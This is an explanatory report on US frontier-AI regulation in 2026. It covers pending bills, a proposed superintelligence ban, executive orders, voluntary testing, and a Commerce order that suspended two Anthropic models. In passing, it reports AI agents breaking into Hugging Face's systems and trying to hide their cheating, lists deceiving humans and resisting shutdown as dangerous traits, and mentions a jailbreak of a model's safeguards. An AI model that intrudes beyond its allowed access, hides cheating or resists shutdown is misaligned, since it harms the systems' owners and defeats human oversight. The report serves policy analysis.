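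The second is influence over the rules themselves. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that make them. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Amodei's outline also describes how a regulated company would like to be regulated.

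This doesn't make the companies' proposals bad. A waiting period would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals, and Amodei says that Anthropic has already delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The cost argument is also weaker for models trained with 10^26 operations than for ordinary software, since a company that can afford such a training run can usually afford to have the model tested. The argument would grow stronger as computing got cheaper and smaller companies reached that threshold. Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act would help, but none of the licensing plans described here has tiers based on company size.

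In September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles against creating new bodies specifically for AI and in favor of using existing sector regulators, according to the news site Forkast. This objection applies most directly to a new department or licensing agency, and less to the Gottheimer and Hawley bills, which would use existing agencies.

### Banning superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them to the public,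 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The penalties are much heavier than in the other bills. A person who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves it. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

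#### What counts as superintelligence?

The definition of artificial superintelligence matters because 20 years in prison is at stake, and the sponsors changed it within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary from Sanders and Casar, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", as well as systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. By September 23, the sponsors had narrowed the definition to an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to their release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

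The first version, from September 3, would probably have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. Roll Call describes AGI as theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning, and superintelligence as AI that would surpass it. The first version covered models that matched human performance, while the September 23 version covered only those better than people in most domains.

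The later wording is still hard to apply because it doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with. Suppose officials listed 100 kinds of mental work, and a model did better than a typical adult at 80 of them and better than leading specialists at 30. It would be superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second. The result would also depend on how officials divided the list, because splitting mathematics into ten kinds of work and treating law as one would make it easier for a model that was good at mathematics to qualify.

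The part about disempowering humanity avoids those problems, but nobody can safely test whether a model can overthrow a government, so officials would have to judge from lesser abilities. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

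Crowell & Moring gives a somewhat different list: accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. The law firm treats these as part of the definition of superintelligence, but they are more likely to be precursors too, because the sponsors' definition doesn't include them and they resemble the traits that Roll Call describes.

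Current models seem to have some of these traits already. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into another company's systems without permission and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That is at least an attempt to deceive people. Frontier models also write code for their own developers, which speeds up AI research. The evidence on weapons is less clear. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, but this doesn't show how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

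If any one of these traits is enough, the ban on precursors could cover the leading models of 2026, even though Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might keep its model by removing the forbidden ability. That could work for detailed knowledge of pathogens. It would be much harder for AI research, because a model that can't help write AI software probably can't help write other software either, and many customers pay for help writing software.

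#### The case for a ban and the problem of China

Sanders and Casar's best argument relies on the companies' own promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely and adequate safeguards were missing. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that those conditions now hold and that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. A law would replace promises that each company can interpret for itself, and no company would have to stop while its rivals carried on.

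Several employees of the companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Others share the concern but have not backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

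The most common objection to a pause is that China would continue developing AI. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and use tools such as export controls to hold back development in other countries.

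Export controls have a mixed record. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records released in November, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. The department also had to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A stricter administration might do better, but the bill's pause would begin before anyone knew whether it had done so.

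The same objection is much weaker against a review before release. The company could keep training its next model while the NSA examined the finished one, so a 30-day review would delay its customers more than its research. A pause on development would stop the research, and it would have no fixed end because it would last until the department existed and had finished its rules. A president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by being slow to set it up, and the Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's head. Under a president who wants to encourage superintelligence, weak rules written quickly might be more likely than a long pause.

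Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, plans a separate bill focused on recursive self-improvement. According to news reports summarized by Crowell & Moring, his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of it until federal guardrails were in place. The bill would also make it a crime to deploy models that destroy civilian populations, and it would punish employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, also wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

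Recursive self-improvement is a better target than superintelligence in one respect: officials can ask how much of a new model other models built, but they can't easily measure whether a model exceeds human cognition. However, a ban on models "capable" of self-improvement depends on where ordinary programming help ends and self-improvement begins, and today's models already write much of the code. The penalties for employees would also discourage the people best placed to spot a danger, unless the bill protects safety researchers, who routinely switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do without them.

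### Waivers and lawsuits

The SANDBOX Act from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that stand in the way of an AI product. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The company would have to explain the benefits it expected and how it would manage risks to health, safety and consumers.

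Cruz argues that agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone imagined the products that AI makes possible, and that supervised trials show which rules are still worth keeping. This approach is sensible for something like a medical device, where a regulator can watch a limited trial and stop it. But the bill would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, because it would give frontier developers no new safety duties. Congress has also not passed general rules for those developers, so they have few requirements to be excused from. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, it would need to decide whether a company could ask the White House to waive the Under Secretary's requirements.

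A draft bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would impose a duty of care on AI developers. They would have to take reasonable steps when designing and running their products to prevent foreseeable harm to users, under rules set by the Federal Trade Commission. Developers would not need advance approval for a model, but they would be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Other bills apply the same idea to AI agents that break into computer systems. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let victims sue the agents' operators and developers. Trahan's CLAIM Act would do the same. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue the developer for its losses.

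Liability has an advantage over licensing because the government doesn't need to know in advance which precautions work. The developer usually knows most about its own model, and having to pay for damage gives it a reason to use that knowledge. A small company with a harmless model would pay little. But Blackburn's duty is limited to harm to users, and most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model that helped the attacker.

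Lawsuits also work badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If L is the loss, p its probability and A everything the company could pay, the company expects to pay at most

p × the smaller of L and A

In the earlier example, an attack with a probability of 0.5 percent would cause a loss of $1 trillion, so the expected loss to society is $5 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets expects to pay no more than $250 million, one-twentieth of that, and less if victims can't prove that the harm would not have happened without the model. It would have good reason to buy a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk, but no financial reason to buy one that cost $1 billion, even though that is only one-fifth of the expected loss it would prevent. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available to victims, but insurers would struggle to price an event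 that has never happened.

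## What has the executive branch done without a statute?

In October 2023 President Biden used a Cold War defense statute to require developers to report on their largest models. President Trump withdrew the requirement on his first day in office in January 2025. Less than a year and a half later, he set up a voluntary program for examining frontier models before release. Trump has mostly relied on his authority over federal agencies and on the companies' consent.

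### Biden's order and the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the secretary of commerce to collect information on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Companies with very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

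Until the secretary chose other criteria, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the state laws and the FRONTIER Act also use. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. ESM3, the biology model that falls far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, was trained with about 10^24 operations, so the order would probably have covered it.

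The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. But a company could do the same training in three months with about 26,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. It would have had to report the model but not the cluster, so officials couldn't have relied on cluster reports to find companies that failed to report their models.

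Biden based these demands on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents steer industry toward military needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, so the risk of prison for its executives is the stronger deterrent.

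Under Justice Jackson's test, this put Biden in the strongest position a president can have, provided that the act covered what he was doing. His order tied the reports to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for purposes including national defense. That is a reasonable argument for asking who holds the weights of a model the military might use, but a weaker one for asking about safety tests on a commercial chatbot. Critics accused Biden of using a law about defense supplies to regulate a consumer industry. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

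Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for foreign customers of American cloud companies. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring the companies to report when a foreigner rented their computers to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

Biden's order required developers to submit reports rather than run tests, although Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes it as having imposed testing requirements. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, a company had to send the results of any tests "that the company has conducted" on dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had run none had no test results to send. The order also gave officials no power to delay a release, however bad the results were.

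The Biden administration said in January 2024 that it had begun making companies submit reports. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump took office, so he only had to revoke the order to end the reporting requirement.

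Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He later described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in his order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The reporting duties in Biden's order are weak evidence for that claim, because the two models that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations by mid-2025, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, both came out after the revocation.

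### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Government testing of frontier models continued after Biden's AI order was revoked. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, an agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the order's reporting duties.

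Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He presented the change as a move away from regulation and directed the center toward national security risks, including those from foreign models. CAISI remained the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. It can test models with published weights without an agreement with the developer, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

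The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan emphasized export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening as ways to keep foreign adversaries from exploiting American AI. It also recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Because the plan is a list of recommendations for federal agencies, it did not require developers to cooperate.

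### The order Trump postponed

Administration officials dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months, but stopped when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Bullock reports that some officials considered requiring a license before a model's release, similar to the FDA's approval of medicines.

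The White House invited technology executives to a May 21 signing ceremony for a much milder order, but Trump called it off that day. According to press reports cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him in the hours before. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen points out that the leaked draft was voluntary and expressly stated that it should not be read as authorizing a licensing system.

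Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm. The only other notable change BGR found in this part of the order added the secretary of commerce to the officials who must be consulted. Görgen describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who would control model testing. The signed order left the central decision with the NSA.

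### What the June order does

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary program for developers. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

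A developer can use the program in three ways:

- It can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems.

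The order relies on measured abilities instead of training compute, so it can cover a model like GPT-5 that does more with less compute. But it considers only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the program. Biden's definition also covered biological and other weapons and models that evade human control.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to do well or badly on it, and avoids telling attackers which abilities the NSA is looking for. But secrecy also makes the program unpredictable for developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government has to share its assessments only "as appropriate", has no deadline for responding, and gives developers little opportunity to challenge a designation. A company could hand over its model and still not know a month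 later whether the testers had found a problem, though the order would not stop it from releasing the model anyway.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although some summaries describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public on November 1. The government could get it as early as August 2, three months before the public. Offering access only on August 31 would also fit the words "up to 30 days". The order doesn't specify when the period starts if a company releases a model straight to the public.

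Anthropic was already releasing Mythos in stages. On the day Trump signed the order, the company said it had added another 150 organizations to the small group with access, according to Fortune (2026). The government's role in choosing partners may therefore be the most important part of the program. A bank with early access can repair its software before criminals get a similar model, but the order provides no criteria for choosing which banks get it.

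The legal basis for these actions is fairly secure because the president is directing his own agencies and asking companies for help. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That limit applies only to this section, and ten days later the administration used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

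A separate section directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Görgen objected that the similar provision in the draft exposed users to criminal liability while developers faced only voluntary requests. The final provision may not help much when a developer's own agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, because the main federal hacking offenses require intent and the developer may not have intended the attack.

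*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4 to review the finished framework. That was almost exactly on schedule. Sen. Mark Warner welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. He was partly right. The order expands the voluntary testing that began under Biden and gives the intelligence agencies a larger role in it, but it doesn't bring back the compulsory reports.

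### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
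2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 took place, while the June order's program mainly covers release. But the outside auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intends, and the company decides whether they are good enough.

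The signatories agreed to meet and develop common standards, but the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and no one is required to publish them or send them to the government. The committee may also be less independent in practice at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

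Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord has no penalties, but it could still have some legal effect because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely advertised having an outside auditor would risk such action. The promise of "robust" internal controls is too vague to create much legal risk.

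Biden had obtained similar promises. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments that included security testing before release, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI had signed Biden's commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not in the new accord, although both train large models. The accord is more specific than Biden's commitments about who inside and outside a company should check the company's work.

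On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The change covers "non-statutory documents", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so it doesn't alter the definitions in any bill or law. The new term makes the debate harder to follow, because Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence and the administration now uses the same term for AI in general.

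### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They have 120 days to report to Trump, so the deadline would be the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

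Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* described the Force's reported charter when the White House had published few details. The group is to consider standards for advanced models, the dangers of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority Clayton would have or whether his job would include reviewing the most advanced models.

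Kupor gave some idea of the group's thinking in an October 12 interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify and enforce compliance. He cited existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as legal authority. Those laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, so they would give officials little basis for demanding an auditor's report in advance.

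On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. That could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company with conflicting legal theories, but it gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case. The department's memorandum lists misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and companies among its targets. It creates no new offenses.

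### Pre-release testing in the three documents

Biden's order, the June order and the accord all deal with testing, but they assign the work to different people.

| | Biden's order (2023) | June order (2026) | September accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every company above the threshold | Developers that volunteer | Six signatories |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data, by default | Models the NSA's director designates | Signatories' frontier models |
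| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to systems |
| Who tests | The company, if it chooses to | The government | The company, with an outsider checking its controls |
| Timing | Continuing reports | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and deployment |
| Who gets the results | The government | The government, and the developer "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's board |
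| Penalty for refusing | Fine or prison under the Defense Production Act | None | None |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | No |

Suppose one of the six signatories trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that is excellent at biology but poor at hacking. Biden's order would have required the company to report any biological tests it had run. The June program wouldn't cover the model, and under the accord the company itself would monitor the danger. Now suppose the company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that is excellent at hacking. The model would have fallen below Biden's default threshold, but the NSA could test it if the company agreed.

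A rule that was mandatory, like the first order, and included government testing, like the second, would address more of the danger than either order alone. No president has tried this, and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information, may not let it demand the model itself.

### Speed, secrets and staying power

Trump signed the June order within two months of the Mythos announcement, and the framework was ready two months after that. Congress has moved far more slowly. Even if it passed the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer might not need an independent assessor until about two years later. That delay is a serious drawback when a new model can suddenly break into systems that older models couldn't.

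Executive action can also have people with security clearances test a model almost immediately. Gottheimer wants the same kind of testers for his mandatory reviews. For cyber risk, this is an advantage over the state laws, whose regulators have no comparable expertise.

But policy made by executive order can also change quickly. The testing period shrank from 90 days to 30 in less than two weeks, after a few calls to the president and without the public comments that an agency rule would have required. The next president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Companies have less reason to build expensive testing procedures around a program that may not last. Staffing is also uncertain, because the June order can direct agencies to hire cybersecurity specialists, but only Congress can provide the money to keep them.

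Trump's voluntary measures are legally secure largely because they require so little. The legal risk rises when a president compels a company to act without a statute written for the purpose, as Biden did with the reporting duties and Trump did with the export controls. Bullock criticizes the export controls for giving the affected company no due process.

The Super Intelligence Force will face the same choice if it recommends mandatory reporting of security breaches. Trump could try to impose it through the Defense Production Act, which the order he revoked relied on, or ask Congress for a reporting requirement like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

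## Who could order a dangerous model stopped, and by what procedure?

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. The government had no formal procedure for stopping a model at the time. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each create one.

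### The Fable 5 order

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Export officials call this an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and use some of its cybersecurity abilities. Another American company had reportedly raised the concern with senior officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

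Commerce eased the order in two steps. On June 26, it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30, it withdrew the license requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

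Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that rival models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, so withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. But it complied and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

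Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said the department had evaluated the risk itself, and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. He also said that such letters, unlike ordinary license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

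### Is using a model an export?

Commerce cited its power under the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement based on that concern.

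The larger problem is that a customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who handles model weights probably receives technology in this sense, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights or source code.

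Three of Commerce's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support that argument. They treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members think it lacks that power now.

The department's best reply is that selling Fable 5's answers does transfer some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on them, a process called distillation. The essay compares this to compiled software, which a skilled programmer can sometimes turn back into source code. Even so, the regulations don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

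Four House members asked Lutnick on June 18 for the evidence behind the order and his conditions for lifting it. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the emerging-technology statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's later answer about "is informed" letters deals with the regulation but doesn't settle whether the statute's steps applied. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the case could do much to clarify the law.

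The government had one good argument for acting this way. If officials believed a model was about to give attackers a serious new weapon, they had no statute designed to stop it and would have had to wait months for one. That is a better reason for issuing a quick order than for withholding the reasons from the company that had to fix the problem.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Two of the four who signed the June 18 letter, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Its section 8 answers several of the letter's questions. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". He must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need her agreement. The procedure has five stages:

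1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination. He must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too close. In that case he explains in writing why he skipped this step, and offers a chance to fix the problem promptly afterward.
2. He issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. He can't issue a second one over the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.
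3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. He has to hand over all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses seven days after his decision if that comes before the 45-day limit.
4. While the provisional order is still in force, he can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a full written finding.
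5. He can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as he likes, if he makes a new finding each time on the facts as they then stand.

An order must state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The developer can ask the secretary at any time to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days. The secretary publishes final orders, with redactions, but has no duty to publish provisional ones.

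The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A model with weak safeguards could therefore pose a "present" risk even if nobody was likely to exploit it for two years. On that reading, the secretary could act on many of the deficiencies assessors find. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be near. Unlike an assessor, the secretary doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits, so he could stop a model that had just passed its assessment.

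The evidence rules also have a gap. Before making a full finding, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using his department's published methods, but only if it has published any, so a secretary who publishes none doesn't need the assessment.

#### What a court could do

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The only exception would be for a claim that the section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company's claim that an otherwise valid order was retaliation for its political speech might not fit that exception, although courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

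After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges mainly ask whether the secretary considered the evidence and explained the decision sensibly, and they don't decide for themselves how dangerous the model is.

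#### Reach and penalties

The secretary's order can stop the whole model, block one group of customers or one risky function, or allow release only with a particular safeguard. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned copies and versions compressed to run on cheaper hardware. It extends to any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer couldn't evade the order by distilling the banned model into a new one. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A rival that had distilled the model as an ordinary customer would probably be free to continue.

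Violating an order can cost $10 million per violation per day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might make more money by ignoring an order than by obeying it if the only sanction were one fine a day. The possibility of prison for willful violations makes ignoring an order much less attractive. The attorney general could also get an injunction without the proof of irreparable harm that courts normally require.

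### Fable 5 under section 8

Suppose section 8 had been law in June 2026, Anthropic had trained Fable 5 with more than 10^26 operations, and Lutnick had served a provisional order on the day he sent the letter.

| Date | What happened | What section 8 would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce sends the letter; Anthropic disables both models | Provisional order takes effect, with its basis and the conditions for ending it |
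| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at Commerce | Last day to send Congress the order and its basis |
| June 18 | Four House members ask for the evidence | Congress already has the preliminary basis |
| June 22 | No public change | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| June 23 | A customer sues | Court can hear only constitutional claims |
| June 26 | Approved organizations regain Mythos 5 | Partial rescission, which the secretary must publish |
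| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls | Full rescission, with notice to Congress by July 7 |
| July 22 | Models back in use | Decision due if Anthropic had requested a hearing on June 22 and the order were still in force |
| July 27 | Models back in use | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| October 20 | Models back in use | A final order issued on July 22 lapses unless renewed |

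Anthropic might have been without its models for just as long. The episode would have ended more than three weeks before the hearing decision was due, and no court would have examined the secretary's evidence.

The benefits to Anthropic would have come earlier. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, whereas a hearing would have entitled it to everything the secretary relied on. The order would have stated what the company had to fix. If officials had given notice first, Anthropic might have repaired the safeguard without switching anything off. Because section 8 doesn't depend on nationality, the secretary could have restricted the risky function for all users and left the rest of the model running.

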